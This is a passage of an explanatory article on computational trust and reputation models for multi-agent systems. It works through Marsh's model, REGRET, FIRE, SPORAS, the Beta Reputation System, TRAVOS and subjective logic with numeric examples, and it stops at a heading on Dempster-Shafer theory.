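# How Agents Combine Their Own Experience with Opinions from Friends and Groups: Trust and Reputation Models in Multi-Agent Systems

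## What the models take in and what they decide

A software agent uses a trust and reputation model to estimate how another agent will behave, so that it can decide how to treat that agent. These models come from research on multi-agent systems, in which many programs with their own goals trade, share work or play games with one another. The deciding agent is called the assessor, and the agent it judges is the target. The assessor's most obvious evidence is its direct experience, which is its own record of past dealings with the target, but in a large population that record is usually short or empty.

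People trading online often have little history with each other. *Trust Among Strangers in Internet Transactions* (Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2002) traced 168,680 sales made by 1,000 eBay sellers between February and June 1999. Of the buyer-seller pairs, 89.0% traded once and 98.9% traded at most four times. Only 17.9% of sales were between a buyer and seller who had traded before, and most of these repeat sales came within a few days of the first purchase, so they were hardly separate dealings. Buyers who relied only on their own experience would have known nothing about most sellers.

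Software agents can easily end up in the same position in the open systems that much of this research is about. Huynh, Jennings and Shadbolt (2004), in *Developing an Integrated Trust and Reputation Model for Open Multi-Agent Systems*, describe these as systems whose agents have many different owners and can enter and leave at any time. Pinyol and Sabater-Mir (2011), in *Computational trust and reputation models for open multi-agent systems*, add that the agents' intentions are unknown. Cryptography can verify who sent a message, and a central authority can forbid certain actions and punish them, but Pinyol and Sabater-Mir point out that neither shows whether a partner's work will be good. To judge that, the assessor needs to hear from agents that have already dealt with the target.

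Hearing from other agents helps, at least when most of what they report is sound. In *A Reputation Game Simulation* (2021), three agents hold the same conversations in two runs, telling the truth or lying at the same moments in both. In one run the agents are "deaf" and ignore one another's opinions. In the other they listen, and their estimates of each other's honesty are much more accurate. The comparison uses one random sequence with three agents, so it illustrates the effect more than it measures it.

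### Three sources and two decisions

A witness is any agent that reports its opinion of the target to the assessor. These opinions are second-hand. A friend is a witness with a lasting tie to the assessor, so the assessor can consult it again and learn over time how good its opinions are. The assessor can also use a group memory, which is a record of opinions that the members of a group build and can read, without knowing any of the contributors. The target's reputation is what the assessor comes to believe about the target based on all these reports.

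Papers differ in how they use "trust" and "reputation". *Reputation assessment* (Taylor, Barakat and colleagues, 2018) uses "trust" for a judgement from the assessor's own experience and "reputation" for one that draws on witnesses. *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* (2023) also counts a record of the agent's own experiences as reputation. The narrower use is helpful because it separates two kinds of evidence that have different weaknesses. Direct experience is scarce, and witnesses' opinions, though plentiful, can mislead because the witness may be lying or have other standards, or the target may treat the witness better than it treats the assessor.

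The assessor then uses the estimate to make a decision. Marsh (1994), in *Formalising Trust as a Computational Concept*, wrote that a cooperating agent must decide with whom to cooperate, to what extent, and when. Later models mostly deal with the first two questions. An assessor that has met a target must choose how far to cooperate with it, and one that can pick its partners must also choose whether to deal with the target at all. Reputation has much of its effect through refusal. Pinyol and Sabater-Mir note that agents with a bad reputation can be excluded because others do not select them, without any authority ordering it. Exclusion here includes both refusing to deal with an agent and cutting the tie to it.

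### The Prisoner's Dilemma and its continuous version

Researchers often test these models on the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game for two players who each choose, without seeing the other's choice, to cooperate or to defect. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Prisoner's Dilemma*, Flood and Dresher persuaded a couple of colleagues to play a game of this form a hundred times in a row in early 1950, and Albert Tucker later added the story about prisoners to make it accessible to psychologists. In that story two suspects sit in separate cells, and each can keep silent (cooperate with the other) or confess (defect). The usual payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0, here with A's first in each cell:

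| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A earns more by defecting whatever B does. It gets 5 instead of 3 if B cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if B defects. If B reasons the same way, both defect and get 1, when they could have had 3 by cooperating. A social dilemma is any situation in which each agent gains by not cooperating, though all do better if all cooperate.

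Suppose A believes that B will cooperate with probability *p*. In this game, cooperating earns A an average of 3*p*, while defecting earns 5*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + 4*p*, which is larger for every value of *p*. If the two meet once and nothing follows from it, a high opinion of B gives A no reason to cooperate, and the higher *p* is, the more A gains on average by defecting.

Defection must therefore have a consequence. One possibility is that A and B meet again. Suppose B plays Tit-for-Tat, a strategy that cooperates first and then copies the partner's previous move. If A defects once and then goes back to cooperating, it collects 5 and then 0, where steady cooperation would have brought 3 and 3. A gains 2 now and loses 3 if they meet again. If the probability of another meeting is *w*, the expected loss is 3*w*, so the defection brings no net gain when *w* is at least two thirds. In *The Trader's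 Dilemma*, Verhoeff (1992) proves that under this condition no strategy can do better against Tit-for-Tat than steady cooperation.

On eBay the nearest equivalent of *w* was 0.179, the share of sales that were repeats. Each repeat follows an earlier sale, so this is also the share of sales that were followed by another between the same pair. An auction differs from the Prisoner's Dilemma because the buyer pays first, and some pairs will have met again after June, but 0.179 is well below two thirds. Other agents can make up the difference. If the agents B will meet tomorrow hear how B treated A, B loses something by defecting even if A and B never meet again. Researchers call this kind of cooperation indirect reciprocity, which means helping those who have a record of helping others.

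Verhoeff's own subject is a continuous version of the game. Two traders exchange boxes, one of rice and one of beans. A full box is cooperation and an empty box is defection, but a trader can also bring a box that is partly full, and a real one might well hold back a few beans. Each player therefore chooses a level of cooperation between 0 and 1. If A chooses *a* and B chooses *b*, Verhoeff takes the four payoffs of the original game and blends them in proportion:

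A's payoff = 3*ab* + 0·*a*(1 − *b*) + 5(1 − *a*)*b* + 1·(1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)

With these numbers the expression simplifies to 1 + 4*b* − *a*(1 + *b*). A's own cooperation always lowers its payoff, at a rate of 1 + *b*, and B's cooperation always raises A's payoff, at a rate of 4 − *a*. If both choose one half, each gets 2.25. The same formula gives the average payoff when the players cooperate fully but only some of the time, with probabilities *a* and *b*. A partner who fills every box three-quarters full is therefore worth as much, on average, as one who brings three full boxes and then an empty one. This is convenient for trust models, which often output a number between 0 and 1 that the assessor can use directly as its level of cooperation.

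Neither version lets a player refuse to play. Marsh repeats an objection by the psychologist Michael Argyle that in everyday life a person who declines to take part gets 0. None of the payoffs above is lower than 0, so a refusal worth 0 never beats playing, even against a partner that always defects. In an experiment, an assessor therefore gains by excluding a bad partner only if it can spend the turn on a better one, or if the simulation gives a higher payoff for staying out.

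### From Marsh's thesis to agents that learn

Marsh's doctoral thesis at the University of Stirling was an early attempt to make trust computable. It represents trust as a number from −1 (complete distrust) up to but not including +1. Zero means neither trust nor distrust, as with a stranger. Marsh excludes +1 because he thinks blind trust, which involves no consideration of the other agent, is not trust.

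To judge a partner, an agent of the type Marsh calls a realist takes the mean of the trust values it remembers from similar situations with that partner. An optimist takes the highest value and a pessimist the lowest. The agent multiplies the result by the utility and the importance of the present situation, and cooperates if the product exceeds a cooperation threshold:

threshold = perceived risk ÷ (perceived competence + trust) × importance

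Marsh tested this on a 10-by-19 grid, where agents that met had to play a Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs above. In one test, a wary realist with a trust of 0.08 in its partner met a trusting realist with a trust of 0.86. After 112 rounds the wary agent was still defecting and had 555 points, while its partner had none. When Marsh changed only the wary agent's type, from realist to optimist, it began to cooperate after 13 rounds. The realist's low starting value had kept its average down, so how the agent summarized its experience mattered more than anything its partner did. The trusting agent had no other agent to warn it about its partner.

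Marsh's agents used only their own experience, and Pinyol and Sabater-Mir list direct interaction as the model's sole source of information. But Marsh's thesis sketches how an agent might use an acquaintance's opinion of a stranger. The agent multiplies the acquaintance's trust in the stranger by its own trust in the acquaintance. With 0.7 and 0.8 the result is 0.56, lower than either, as Marsh wanted. The rule fails for distrust. If I distrust an acquaintance at −0.5, and it distrusts the stranger at −0.5, the product is +0.25, so I trust the stranger because an agent I distrust distrusts it. Marsh also recognized that a trust value of 50% may mean different things to different agents.

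Models that appeared between about 2000 and 2006 made witnesses a standard part of the calculation. In the survey by Taylor and colleagues, TrustNet (2000) sends requests to agents that the assessor has dealt with, which can then ask their own neighbours, while SPORAS (2000) collects ratings at a central authority. REGRET (2001) and FIRE (2004) combine several sources of information, and the Beta Reputation System (2002) and TRAVOS (2005) use counts of good and bad dealings. *A Review of Theoretical and Practical Challenges of Trusted Autonomy* (Abbass, Leu and Merrick, 2016) describes the move from simple statistical functions like Marsh's to Bayesian models, which treat the target's chance of keeping its word as an unknown probability and estimate it from past outcomes.

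In more recent work, agents often learn how to respond to a reputation. In *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026), agents labeled good or bad meet in random pairs. Each sees the other's label with a fixed probability and otherwise treats the other as good. The agents learn by trial and error whether to cooperate, based on their own label and the one they see. The designers still fix the rule that assigns a new label after each meeting. *SODE* (2026) gives language-model agents a stranger's public score and a short history, and tests whether they cooperate more with partners of good standing.

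### Five agents and one target

The models differ most in how they merge the evidence, as a hypothetical example shows. Agent A is considering whether to deal with agent B. A and its two friends, F1 and F2, belong to a group with two other members, G1 and G2, whom A knows only through the group's memory. All five have dealt with B before.

| Agent | Relation to A | Dealings with B | Went well | Share |
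|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | the assessor itself | 4 | 3 | 0.75 |
| F1 | friend | 10 | 7 | 0.70 |
| F2 | friend | 20 | 6 | 0.30 |
| G1 | group member | 2 | 1 | 0.50 |
| G2 | group member | 4 | 1 | 0.25 |

A can judge how good a partner B is by the share of dealings with B that went well. In A's own experience, that share is 0.75. If A averages its own share with those of its two friends, it gets (0.75 + 0.70 + 0.30) ÷ 3, or 0.583. The average over all five members is 0.50. If A instead pools the dealings, 18 of 40 went well, which is 0.45.

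The last two figures come from the same facts, weighted differently. Averaging opinions gives G1, with two dealings, the same weight as F2, with twenty. Pooling gives each dealing equal weight, so F2 supplies half of the evidence. Without F2, the pooled share would be 12 of 20, or 0.60. Taylor and colleagues describe both methods and say that both require witnesses to be honest and to rate dealings in the same way as the assessor.

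A's 0.75 may also be luck. If B really behaved well 45% of the time, an agent with four dealings would still see three or more go well about 24% of the time, so the 0.75 is weak evidence that B is better than the pooled figure suggests. In these models, the estimate has low reliability, a number for how much it should count given the amount and consistency of the data behind it, and A is left with a good deal of uncertainty. Luck explains the gap between the friends less well. If their thirty outcomes were reassigned at random, F1 would get seven or more of the thirteen good ones only about 4.5% of the time. B may treat F1 better than F2, F2 may be harder to please, or one of them may be lying, but the table doesn't show which.

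If A deals only with partners whose estimated cooperation is above one half, it accepts B based on its own experience or the average with its friends, but rejects B based on the pooled share. The average over the group is exactly one half. If A deals with B anyway, in the continuous game, and uses its estimate as its level of cooperation, its payoff depends on which summary it uses. Suppose B cooperates at 0.45. If A plays 0.75, it gets 1.71 and B gets 3.21. If A plays 0.45, both get 2.15.

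## Fixed weights for each source, scaled by reliability

Averaging opinions and pooling dealings both ignore whether A dealt with B itself or heard about the dealing from a friend. A knows how well its own four dealings with B served it, but has only its friends' word for the other thirty. A weighted mean lets a designer account for this difference. The agent multiplies each source's estimate by a weight, adds the results and divides by the sum of the weights. The share of dealings that went well is 0.75 for A and 0.433 for its friends. If A's own record counts twice as much as its friends' reports, A's estimate of B is (2 × 0.75 + 0.433) ÷ 3, or 0.64.

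A weight of 2 seems high for a record of four dealings, and the same weight would apply if A had dealt with B only once. Two models from the early 2000s, REGRET and FIRE, address this by weighting each estimate in proportion to its reliability.

### REGRET

Sabater and Sierra published the first version of REGRET in 2001. Sabater i Mir (2003), in *Trust and reputation for agent societies*, describes a fuller version for electronic markets whose traders may also be allies or rivals. After each deal, the assessor compares the contract with what it received and gives the outcome a value between −1 and +1. It keeps separate scores for aspects such as price and quality, and can combine them using another set of fixed weights. In the thesis's example of a good seller, price and quality have weights of 0.3 each, and prompt delivery and correct quantities have weights of 0.2 each.

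Direct trust is the mean of these values, with more weight on recent ones. Its reliability is a count term multiplied by a deviation term:

reliability = sin(π*n* ÷ 2*m*) × (1 − average distance of the values from their mean)

Here *n* is the number of dealings and *m* is the threshold from which the count term stays at 1. Suppose a good dealing counts as +1 and a bad one as −1, all dealings weigh the same, and *m* is 10. A's three good dealings and one bad one have a mean of 0.5, and the count term is 0.59. The good dealings lie 0.5 from the mean and the bad one lies 1.5 from it, so the average deviation is 0.75. The deviation term is 0.25, and the reliability is only 0.15.

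This deviation term gives low reliability to partners that are sometimes very good and sometimes very bad. If exactly half of a thousand dealings with B went well, an assessor would know B's average precisely, but the formula would give that average a reliability of zero. The term mostly measures how far the next dealing may fall from the average, rather than how well the assessor knows the average.

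When direct trust is unreliable, an assessor in REGRET turns to witnesses. Agents that deal with each other often may base their opinions on the same events, so asking them all could count those events several times. To choose witnesses, the assessor draws a network of the agents that have dealt with the target, linking those that have frequent contact. The network may fall into separate groups with no links between them. In each group, the assessor asks the "cut-points", the agents whose removal would break the group apart, or the agent with the most links if there are no cut-points.

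Suppose F1 trades regularly with both G1 and G2, which do not trade with each other, and F2 trades with none of them. F1 is then a cut-point and F2 is a group by itself, so A asks only its two friends. Huynh (2006), in *Trust and Reputation in Open Multi-Agent Systems*, objects that one agent cannot necessarily speak for everyone in its group. In this example, A would miss the six dealings of G1 and G2.

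Each witness reports a trust value and its reliability. The assessor averages the trust values, weighting each by the witness's credibility. It judges credibility from the witness's past accuracy or the witness's ties to the target. If F1 reports +0.4, F2 reports −0.4 and A finds them equally credible, the witness reputation is 0. F2's report gets no extra weight for being based on twenty dealings rather than F1's ten, as in a plain average of opinions.

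REGRET also has two estimates that require no reports about the target. The first, neighbourhood reputation, comes from the target's associates. If an agent that cooperates closely with the target sells good quality, the assessor presumes that the target does too. Sabater i Mir calls this prejudice, but argues that it has a good side among software agents, which will choose their partners carefully if they know that others judge them by those partners. The second, system reputation, is a default rating for the target's role and organization. In the thesis's example, agents of one company rate any seller from another company at −0.6 for prices and −0.8 for quality.

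The assessor merges these estimates in a fixed order. Witness reputation gets a share of the weight equal to its reliability. Neighbourhood reputation gets its own reliability times whatever is left, system reputation does the same with what remains after that, and a general default value takes the rest. If the three reliabilities are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5, the four shares are 0.5, 0.2, 0.15 and 0.15. The assessor then combines the resulting reputation with its direct trust, whose reliability is *r*:

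trust = *r* × direct trust + (1 − *r*) × reputation

If A knows nothing about B's associates or role and uses a default of 0, its reputation value for B is 0, and its trust in B is 0.15 × 0.5, or 0.07. Adding 1 and halving turns this into 0.54 on a scale from 0 to 1. Reputation loses all influence when *r* reaches 1, but if B kept treating A well three times out of four, *r* would never exceed 0.25, and A would always give reputation at least three quarters of the weight.

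Much of REGRET depends on a map of social ties. Huynh, Jennings and Shadbolt (2006) object in *An integrated trust and reputation model for open multi-agent systems* that the model does not specify how an agent would build one. Sabater i Mir assumes that each agent already has such a map, possibly incomplete or wrong, and treats building it as outside the scope of the work.

### FIRE's ratings, referrals and references

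In 2004 Huynh, Jennings and Shadbolt, in *FIRE*, took over REGRET's treatment of direct experience and replaced the parts that need a social map. Ratings again run from −1 to +1, and reliability is again the product of a count term and a deviation term, but both are simpler:

count term = *n* ÷ *m*, or 1 if *n* is larger than *m*

deviation term = 1 − half the average distance of the ratings from their mean

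With a threshold of 10, A's four dealings give a count term of 0.4 and a deviation term of 1 − 0.375 = 0.625. The reliability is 0.25, compared with 0.15 in REGRET. The deviation term can't fall below one half, although Huynh describes it as falling to 0 when ratings vary a lot. Ratings between −1 and +1 differ from their mean by at most 1 on average, so erratic behaviour can at most halve an estimate's reliability.

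Huynh's thesis also changes the recency weights. REGRET makes a rating's weight proportional to its date, counted from the start. If A dealt with B on days 1 and 2, the later dealing gets twice the weight of the earlier one. If the dealings were on days 100 and 101, they get almost equal weights, though they are just as far apart. In the thesis, a rating's weight shrinks exponentially with its age, halving every five rounds in the experiments.

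An agent using FIRE needs only a list of acquaintances to find witnesses. A asks the few acquaintances most likely to know B. If an acquaintance has dealt with B, it returns its ratings. Otherwise, it gives A the names of others that may have dealt with B, and A asks them next. In Huynh's thesis, each agent passes on two names, and the search stops after a chain of five referrals. Stopping there saves time, and Huynh also expects distant witnesses to be less relevant. The method assumes that agents are willing to answer and refer, but self-interested agents may not be.

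Witnesses send individual ratings rather than opinions, so A can treat their ratings like its own record. The friends' thirty ratings, thirteen good and seventeen bad, have a mean of −0.133. Thirty is above the threshold, so the count term is 1 and the reliability equals the deviation term, 0.509.

A newcomer may have no record of B and no acquaintance that can lead it to a witness, so FIRE adds certified references. After each dealing, B asks its partner for a signed rating, which it stores and can later show to others. The signature stops B from altering a rating, but B can still choose which ones to show. Huynh and colleagues assume that B will show only its best ratings, so references probably overestimate B.

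The fourth source is a set of rules that the agent's owner writes about roles. Huynh and colleagues give the example of a rule that an ordinary seller delivers slightly less quality than agreed (−0.2), and the buyer believes this rule with a strength of only 0.3.

### Merging the estimates

FIRE multiplies the coefficient of each source by the reliability of its estimate, and uses the product as the weight in a weighted mean:

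estimate = sum of (coefficient × reliability × value) ÷ sum of (coefficient × reliability)

In the 2004 experiments the coefficients are 4 for role rules, 2 for direct experience, 1 for witnesses and 0.5 for certified references. Suppose A has no rule about B's role and B shows no references. A's own record then has a weight of 2 × 0.25 = 0.5, and the friends' ratings have a weight of 1 × 0.509. The estimate is

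(0.5 × 0.5 − 0.509 × 0.133) ÷ (0.5 + 0.509) = 0.18

or 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1. A's four dealings count almost exactly as much as its friends' thirty. The result also has its own reliability, which is the sum of the weights divided by the sum of all four coefficients, here 1.009 ÷ 7.5, or 0.13. It is low partly because the coefficients for role rules and references count in the divisor even though A has neither.

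Suppose B keeps treating A well three times out of four, while the friends' ratings stay the same. The balance then moves toward A's own record:

| A's dealings with B | Went well | Reliability of A's record | Its share of the weight | Estimate (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0.43 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.25 | 50% | 0.59 |
| 8 | 6 | 0.50 | 66% | 0.64 |
| 12 | 9 | 0.625 | 71% | 0.66 |
| 40 | 30 | 0.625 | 71% | 0.66 |

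A's estimate stops moving once A reaches the threshold of ten dealings. If B simply treats A better than it treats A's friends, the right estimate for A is 0.75, but A's estimate will stay at about 0.66 however many more dealings they have. The friends keep 29% of the weight because the coefficient for witnesses never shrinks.

References can distort A's estimate more than their low coefficient suggests. B has 18 good ratings from all its dealings and could show A ten of them. Their mean is +1, the count term is 1, and the deviation term is also 1 because the ratings all agree. B's selection therefore gives the references the highest possible reliability. Their weight equals their coefficient, 0.5, and A's estimate of B rises from 0.59 to 0.73. At least five of the ten must come from F1 or F2, whose ratings A has already counted as witness reports. Huynh argues that FIRE avoids double counting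 because agents exchange only first-hand ratings, but the formula can still count the same rating twice, as a report and as a reference.

The estimate also depends on the shape of the count term. Huynh's thesis replaces *n* ÷ *m* with a curve that rises faster, reaching 0.94 with four fresh ratings. The thesis keeps the 2 to 1 ratio between direct experience and witnesses, but the new curve raises A's estimate from 0.59 to 0.65.

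### Comparison with SPORAS

Huynh and colleagues tested FIRE against Zacharia and Maes's SPORAS, whose central service keeps one public reputation for each user, from 0 to 3,000, and updates it after every rating:

new reputation = old reputation + (1 ÷ θ) × damping × rater's reputation × (rating − expected rating)

Ratings run from 0.1 to 1, and the expected rating is the old reputation divided by 3,000. The damping factor is close to 1 for most users and falls for those near the top, so their reputations change slowly. θ controls how far one rating moves a user's reputation. If θ is 10, a user at 1,500 who gets a rating of 1 from a user at 3,000 gains almost 150 points. New users start at 0 and nobody can fall below that, so a user with a bad reputation gains nothing by leaving and returning under a new name.

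In the test, providers and consumers sit at random points on a sphere. A provider's service gets worse with distance, so the same provider can be good for one consumer and poor for another. Each use of a service gives the consumer a utility between −10 and +10. The 2004 experiment had 100 providers (10 good, 55 ordinary, 25 unpredictable and 10 bad) and three groups of 500 consumers. One group chose providers using FIRE, another used SPORAS, and the third chose at random.

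FIRE's consumers gained about 40% more utility than those using SPORAS. Huynh's thesis reports the same lead with a harsher set of providers, 45 of them bad, and explains that the percentage compares gains above random choice, which yielded about −1. In their tenth interaction, FIRE's consumers got 5.53 and SPORAS's got 3.62, which are 6.53 and 4.62 above that baseline, a difference of 41%. FIRE also used much less information, averaging 3.28 ratings per evaluation after the first ten rounds, compared with 15.55 for SPORAS.

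Huynh and colleagues attribute FIRE's lead over SPORAS to the extra weight it puts on direct experience. SPORAS treats all ratings alike, even when they come from consumers at very different distances from the provider. Another of their tests fits this explanation. When all 100 providers were good, an agent had little to learn except which one served it best, and FIRE still did better. But FIRE also differs from SPORAS in other ways, including its use of references, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the weights.

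FIRE also performed better when conditions changed. In a run where providers and consumers joined, left and moved, and providers' quality changed, its consumers kept getting between 4 and 5, while those using SPORAS did little better than random choice. Huynh credits the recency weights, which make older ratings count less.

### What each source adds

Huynh and colleagues also compared consumers that used only direct experience with consumers that used witness reports as well. The reports helped for about the first 40 dealings. After about 50, the reports made no further difference, because the consumers without them had caught up by learning from their own bad experiences.

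This result depends on the setting. When Huynh repeated the comparison for the thesis, the consumers with witness reports stayed ahead through all 200 dealings plotted. One possible reason is the larger number of bad providers, since learning alone leads to more bad dealings when nearly half of the candidates are bad. But the formula had also changed, so the experiments don't show which change was responsible.

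Certified references helped earliest. In the 2004 experiment, consumers that used them in addition to direct experience and witnesses gained 1.5 units more on their first dealing than consumers without them, and stayed ahead for the first 44 dealings. After that they occasionally fell slightly behind, because the providers always showed their best ratings. The effect was larger in the thesis, where consumers with references were getting 5.89 by the tenth dealing and those without them 2.57. References also save the work of searching. An experiment that added only references to direct experience ran about 15 times faster than one that added only witness reports.

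In all of these tests, consumers became better at choosing providers. The providers had no reason to improve, because their quality did not depend on how many customers they kept. The experiments therefore show how merged reports help an assessor that can choose its partners, but not whether a bad reputation makes agents behave better.

The coefficients are another weak point, because the designers set them by hand. In the 2004 version, role rules counted twice as much as direct experience, while in the thesis the two count the same. Huynh chose both sets based on how trustworthy each source seemed, and acknowledges that no experiment could cover all possible values. In a later chapter of the thesis, agents adjust the coefficients themselves by tracking how accurate each source has been.

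The basic version of FIRE also assumes that every agent reports honestly. Pinyol and Sabater-Mir list it among the models that do not consider cheating, and REGRET among those that do. Huynh and colleagues recognize that the assumption does not suit open systems, and the thesis adds a check on witnesses' past accuracy. Without that check, the reliability formula favours a consistent liar. If A's only witness sent thirty invented bad ratings, their perfect agreement would give them a reliability of 1, compared with 0.509 for the friends' thirty honest ratings. A's estimate of B would drop to 0.25, although three of A's own four dealings with B went well.

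## Counting reports as evidence and measuring uncertainty

REGRET and FIRE use weights and reliability formulas chosen by judgement. Another group of models, mostly from 2002 onward, relies on probability theory. These models assume that B keeps its side of a deal with a fixed but unknown probability, and they treat each past dealing as one observation for estimating that probability. An opinion about B is then a count of good dealings and a count of bad ones.

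### The beta distribution

A can compare each possible value of this probability, *p*, with its own record. B would produce three good dealings and one bad one, in a given order, with probability *p*³(1 − *p*). That is 0.105 if *p* is 0.75 and 0.050 if *p* is 0.45, so the record favours 0.75, but only by about two to one. If A thought all values equally likely before its first dealing, it can turn these results into a curve that shows how likely each value is now. It only has to rescale them so that the area under the curve is 1. Statisticians call this curve a beta distribution. After *r* good and *s* bad dealings, its formula is

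density of *p* = *p*ʳ(1 − *p*)ˢ ÷ *C*

where *C* is the area under *p*ʳ(1 − *p*)ˢ between 0 and 1. The curve is flat before any dealings and usually gets narrower as they accumulate. Its mean is the probability that the next dealing will go well:

estimate = (*r* + 1) ÷ (*r* + *s* + 2)

A's estimate of B is 4 ÷ 6, or 0.667, which is lower than 0.75, the share of good dealings in A's record. The formula works as if A had started with two imaginary dealings, one good and one bad. These give a stranger an estimate of one half and keep A from concluding after a single good dealing that B never fails. Their effect shrinks as the record grows.

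*The Beta Reputation System* (Jøsang and Ismail, 2002) uses this mean, rescaled to run from −1 to +1, as a reputation score. A central service adds up the counts from everyone who has dealt with the target. A dealing can be partly good and partly bad. In the continuous Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, a box that B fills three-quarters full could count as 0.75 of a good dealing and 0.25 of a bad one.

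If A adds its friends' counts to its own, it has 16 good dealings and 18 bad ones, and its estimate is 17 ÷ 36, or 0.472. If A requires an estimate above one half, it would accept B on its own record but reject B on the combined counts. F2's twenty dealings make up 59% of the evidence and A's four only 12%. FIRE's coefficients gave A's own record half the weight and produced an estimate of 0.59 from the same facts.

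The sum is correct only if the reports cover different dealings. Jøsang and Ismail warn against counting the same feedback twice. Suppose F1 had already added F2's counts to its own and passed on the total, 13 good dealings out of 30. A would then count F2's twenty dealings twice, and its estimate would fall to 23 ÷ 56, or 0.41.

Adding counts also assumes that B doesn't change. Jøsang and Ismail therefore let the service multiply all older counts by a forgetting factor whenever new feedback arrives. With a factor of 0.9, the counts never add up to more than ten. If B behaved well 25 times and then always badly, its estimate would fall below one half after seven bad dealings, or after 26 without forgetting. But the estimate for an agent with a perfect record could never exceed 11 ÷ 12, or about 0.92.

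### Confidence, and when to ask others

The mean does not show how much evidence there is. *A Probabilistic Approach for Maintaining Trust Based on Evidence* (Wang, Hang and Singh, 2014) gives the example of one good outcome in two dealings and 100 good outcomes in 200. Both records have a mean of one half, but the second is much stronger evidence.

Teacy, Patel and colleagues (2006), in *TRAVOS*, measure this difference with a number they call confidence. TRAVOS is a trust model that uses the same beta mean. The assessor chooses a margin of error and calculates the probability that the true value of *p* lies within that margin of its estimate:

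confidence = area under the beta curve from (estimate − margin) to (estimate + margin)

With a margin of 0.1, the confidence is 0.30 for one good outcome out of two and above 0.99 for 100 out of 200. A's own record gives a confidence of 0.39, so A should think its estimate of 0.667 is probably off by more than 0.1.

An agent using TRAVOS asks others only if its confidence falls below a minimum that the designer sets. Teacy and colleagues reason that an agent with a long record of its own gains little from reports and risks being misled by them. If the minimum is 0.7, A must ask its friends about B. Adding their counts raises A's confidence to 0.77, which is above the minimum.

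If B keeps treating A well three times out of four, A will pass the minimum confidence after about twenty dealings and stop using its friends' reports. FIRE's estimate for this case stayed at 0.66 because the witnesses never lost their weight, but in TRAVOS A's estimate can move toward the correct 0.75. The change is abrupt, though. After 16 dealings, 12 of them good, A's confidence is still just under 0.7, so A adds its friends' counts to its own and gets 0.54. After 20 dealings, 15 of them good, A relies on its own record and gets 0.73. The estimate rises by 0.19 over four ordinary dealings, mostly because A no longer includes its friends' counts.

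Teacy and colleagues tested the parts of TRAVOS on 101 simulated providers, whose probabilities of keeping a contract ranged from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. Consumers with little experience of the providers estimated these probabilities about as well from reports alone as from reports combined with their own experience. In some cases the combination did marginally worse, which Teacy and colleagues attribute to TRAVOS usually trusting direct experience more than reports.

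### When pooled counts are as good as one's own

Teacy and colleagues state two conditions under which A can use its friends' dealings as if they were its own. B must behave the same way toward everyone, and the witnesses must report their dealings accurately and truthfully. They add that witnesses must judge success by the same standard as A. If F2 counts a late delivery as a failure and A doesn't, A will misjudge B if it relies on F2's counts, even though F2 is honest and B treats everyone alike.

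In the example, at least one of these conditions has probably failed, because F1 and F2 would rarely differ this much by chance. If B treats A and F1 better than F2, the pooled estimate of 0.472 is too low for A, and the confidence of 0.77 doesn't apply to A specifically because it describes an average over all three agents. The beta calculation can't reveal this problem because it uses only the totals.

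A witness can also gain influence by claiming more dealings. If F2 reported 60 good dealings out of 200, the same proportion as before, A's estimate would drop from 0.47 to 0.33. TRAVOS therefore reduces the counts of witnesses whose earlier reports proved inaccurate. The Beta Reputation System can also discount reports, using a method from a logic that represents uncertainty directly.

### Belief, disbelief and uncertainty

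Jøsang introduced subjective logic in *A Logic for Uncertain Probabilities*. In this logic, an opinion divides a total weight of 1 into belief, disbelief and uncertainty. In an opinion about B, belief is the weight behind "B will cooperate", disbelief is the weight behind "B will not", and uncertainty is the weight that the evidence doesn't assign to either. An agent that knows nothing about B has an uncertainty of 1. An opinion without any uncertainty is an ordinary probability, and Jøsang thinks such opinions are unnatural in practice because nobody has unlimited evidence.

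Jøsang, Cho and Chen (2018), in *Uncertainty Characteristics of Subjective Opinions*, give the conversion from counts. With the usual starting weight of 2, it is

belief = *r* ÷ (*r* + *s* + 2)

disbelief = *s* ÷ (*r* + *s* + 2)

uncertainty = 2 ÷ (*r* + *s* + 2)

A's opinion of B is 0.50 belief, 0.17 disbelief and 0.33 uncertainty. F2's, from twenty dealings, is 0.27, 0.64 and 0.09.

To get a single probability, A adds a share of the uncertainty to its belief. Jøsang calls this share the base rate, the probability A would assign without any evidence about B in particular. With a base rate of one half, A gets 0.50 + 0.5 × 0.33, or 0.667, which is the beta mean again. If A knew that 90% of agents like B are good partners, it could use 0.9 instead and get 0.80. *Subjective Logic* (Jøsang, 2016) gives an example with a belief of 0.4, an uncertainty of 0.4 and a base rate of 0.9. The resulting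 probability is 0.76, and nearly half of it comes from the base rate.

The conversion loses nothing, so A could work with counts throughout. The three weights are useful when a report passes through a friend that A only partly trusts. A first forms an opinion of the friend as a source of advice. If F2's earlier reports proved right three times and wrong once, this opinion is 0.50, 0.17 and 0.33, the same as A's opinion of B. A then multiplies F2's belief and disbelief about B by its own belief in F2, and everything else becomes uncertainty:

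| | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F2's opinion of B | 0.27 | 0.64 | 0.09 | 0.32 |
| The same opinion after discounting by A | 0.14 | 0.32 | 0.55 | 0.41 |

The discounted opinion is still unfavourable, but more than half of it is now uncertainty. If A completely distrusted F2, the whole opinion would become uncertainty. Subjective logic therefore avoids the flaw in Marsh's multiplication rule, where distrusting an agent that distrusts a stranger made the stranger look trustworthy.

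A can turn the discounted opinion back into counts and add them to its own. F2's twenty dealings now count as 1.67, of which 0.5 are good. If A trusts F1 to the same degree, F1's ten dealings count as 1.43. Adding these to A's four dealings gives an estimate of 0.60, compared with 0.47 without discounting.

If A's belief in a friend is 0.5, the friend's report can never count for more than two dealings, even if it covers a thousand, because at least half of the discounted opinion is uncertainty. If the belief is 0.9, the limit is 18. The cap protects A against inflated counts, but it also makes A discard most of what an honest but little-known witness has seen.

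The Beta Reputation System bases the belief in a witness on that witness's own reputation. Jøsang and Ismail consider it natural to give more weight to feedback from highly reputed agents. But this reputation reflects how an agent behaves in transactions, and an agent that always delivers on time may still give poor advice about its competitors.

### Dempster-Shafer theory

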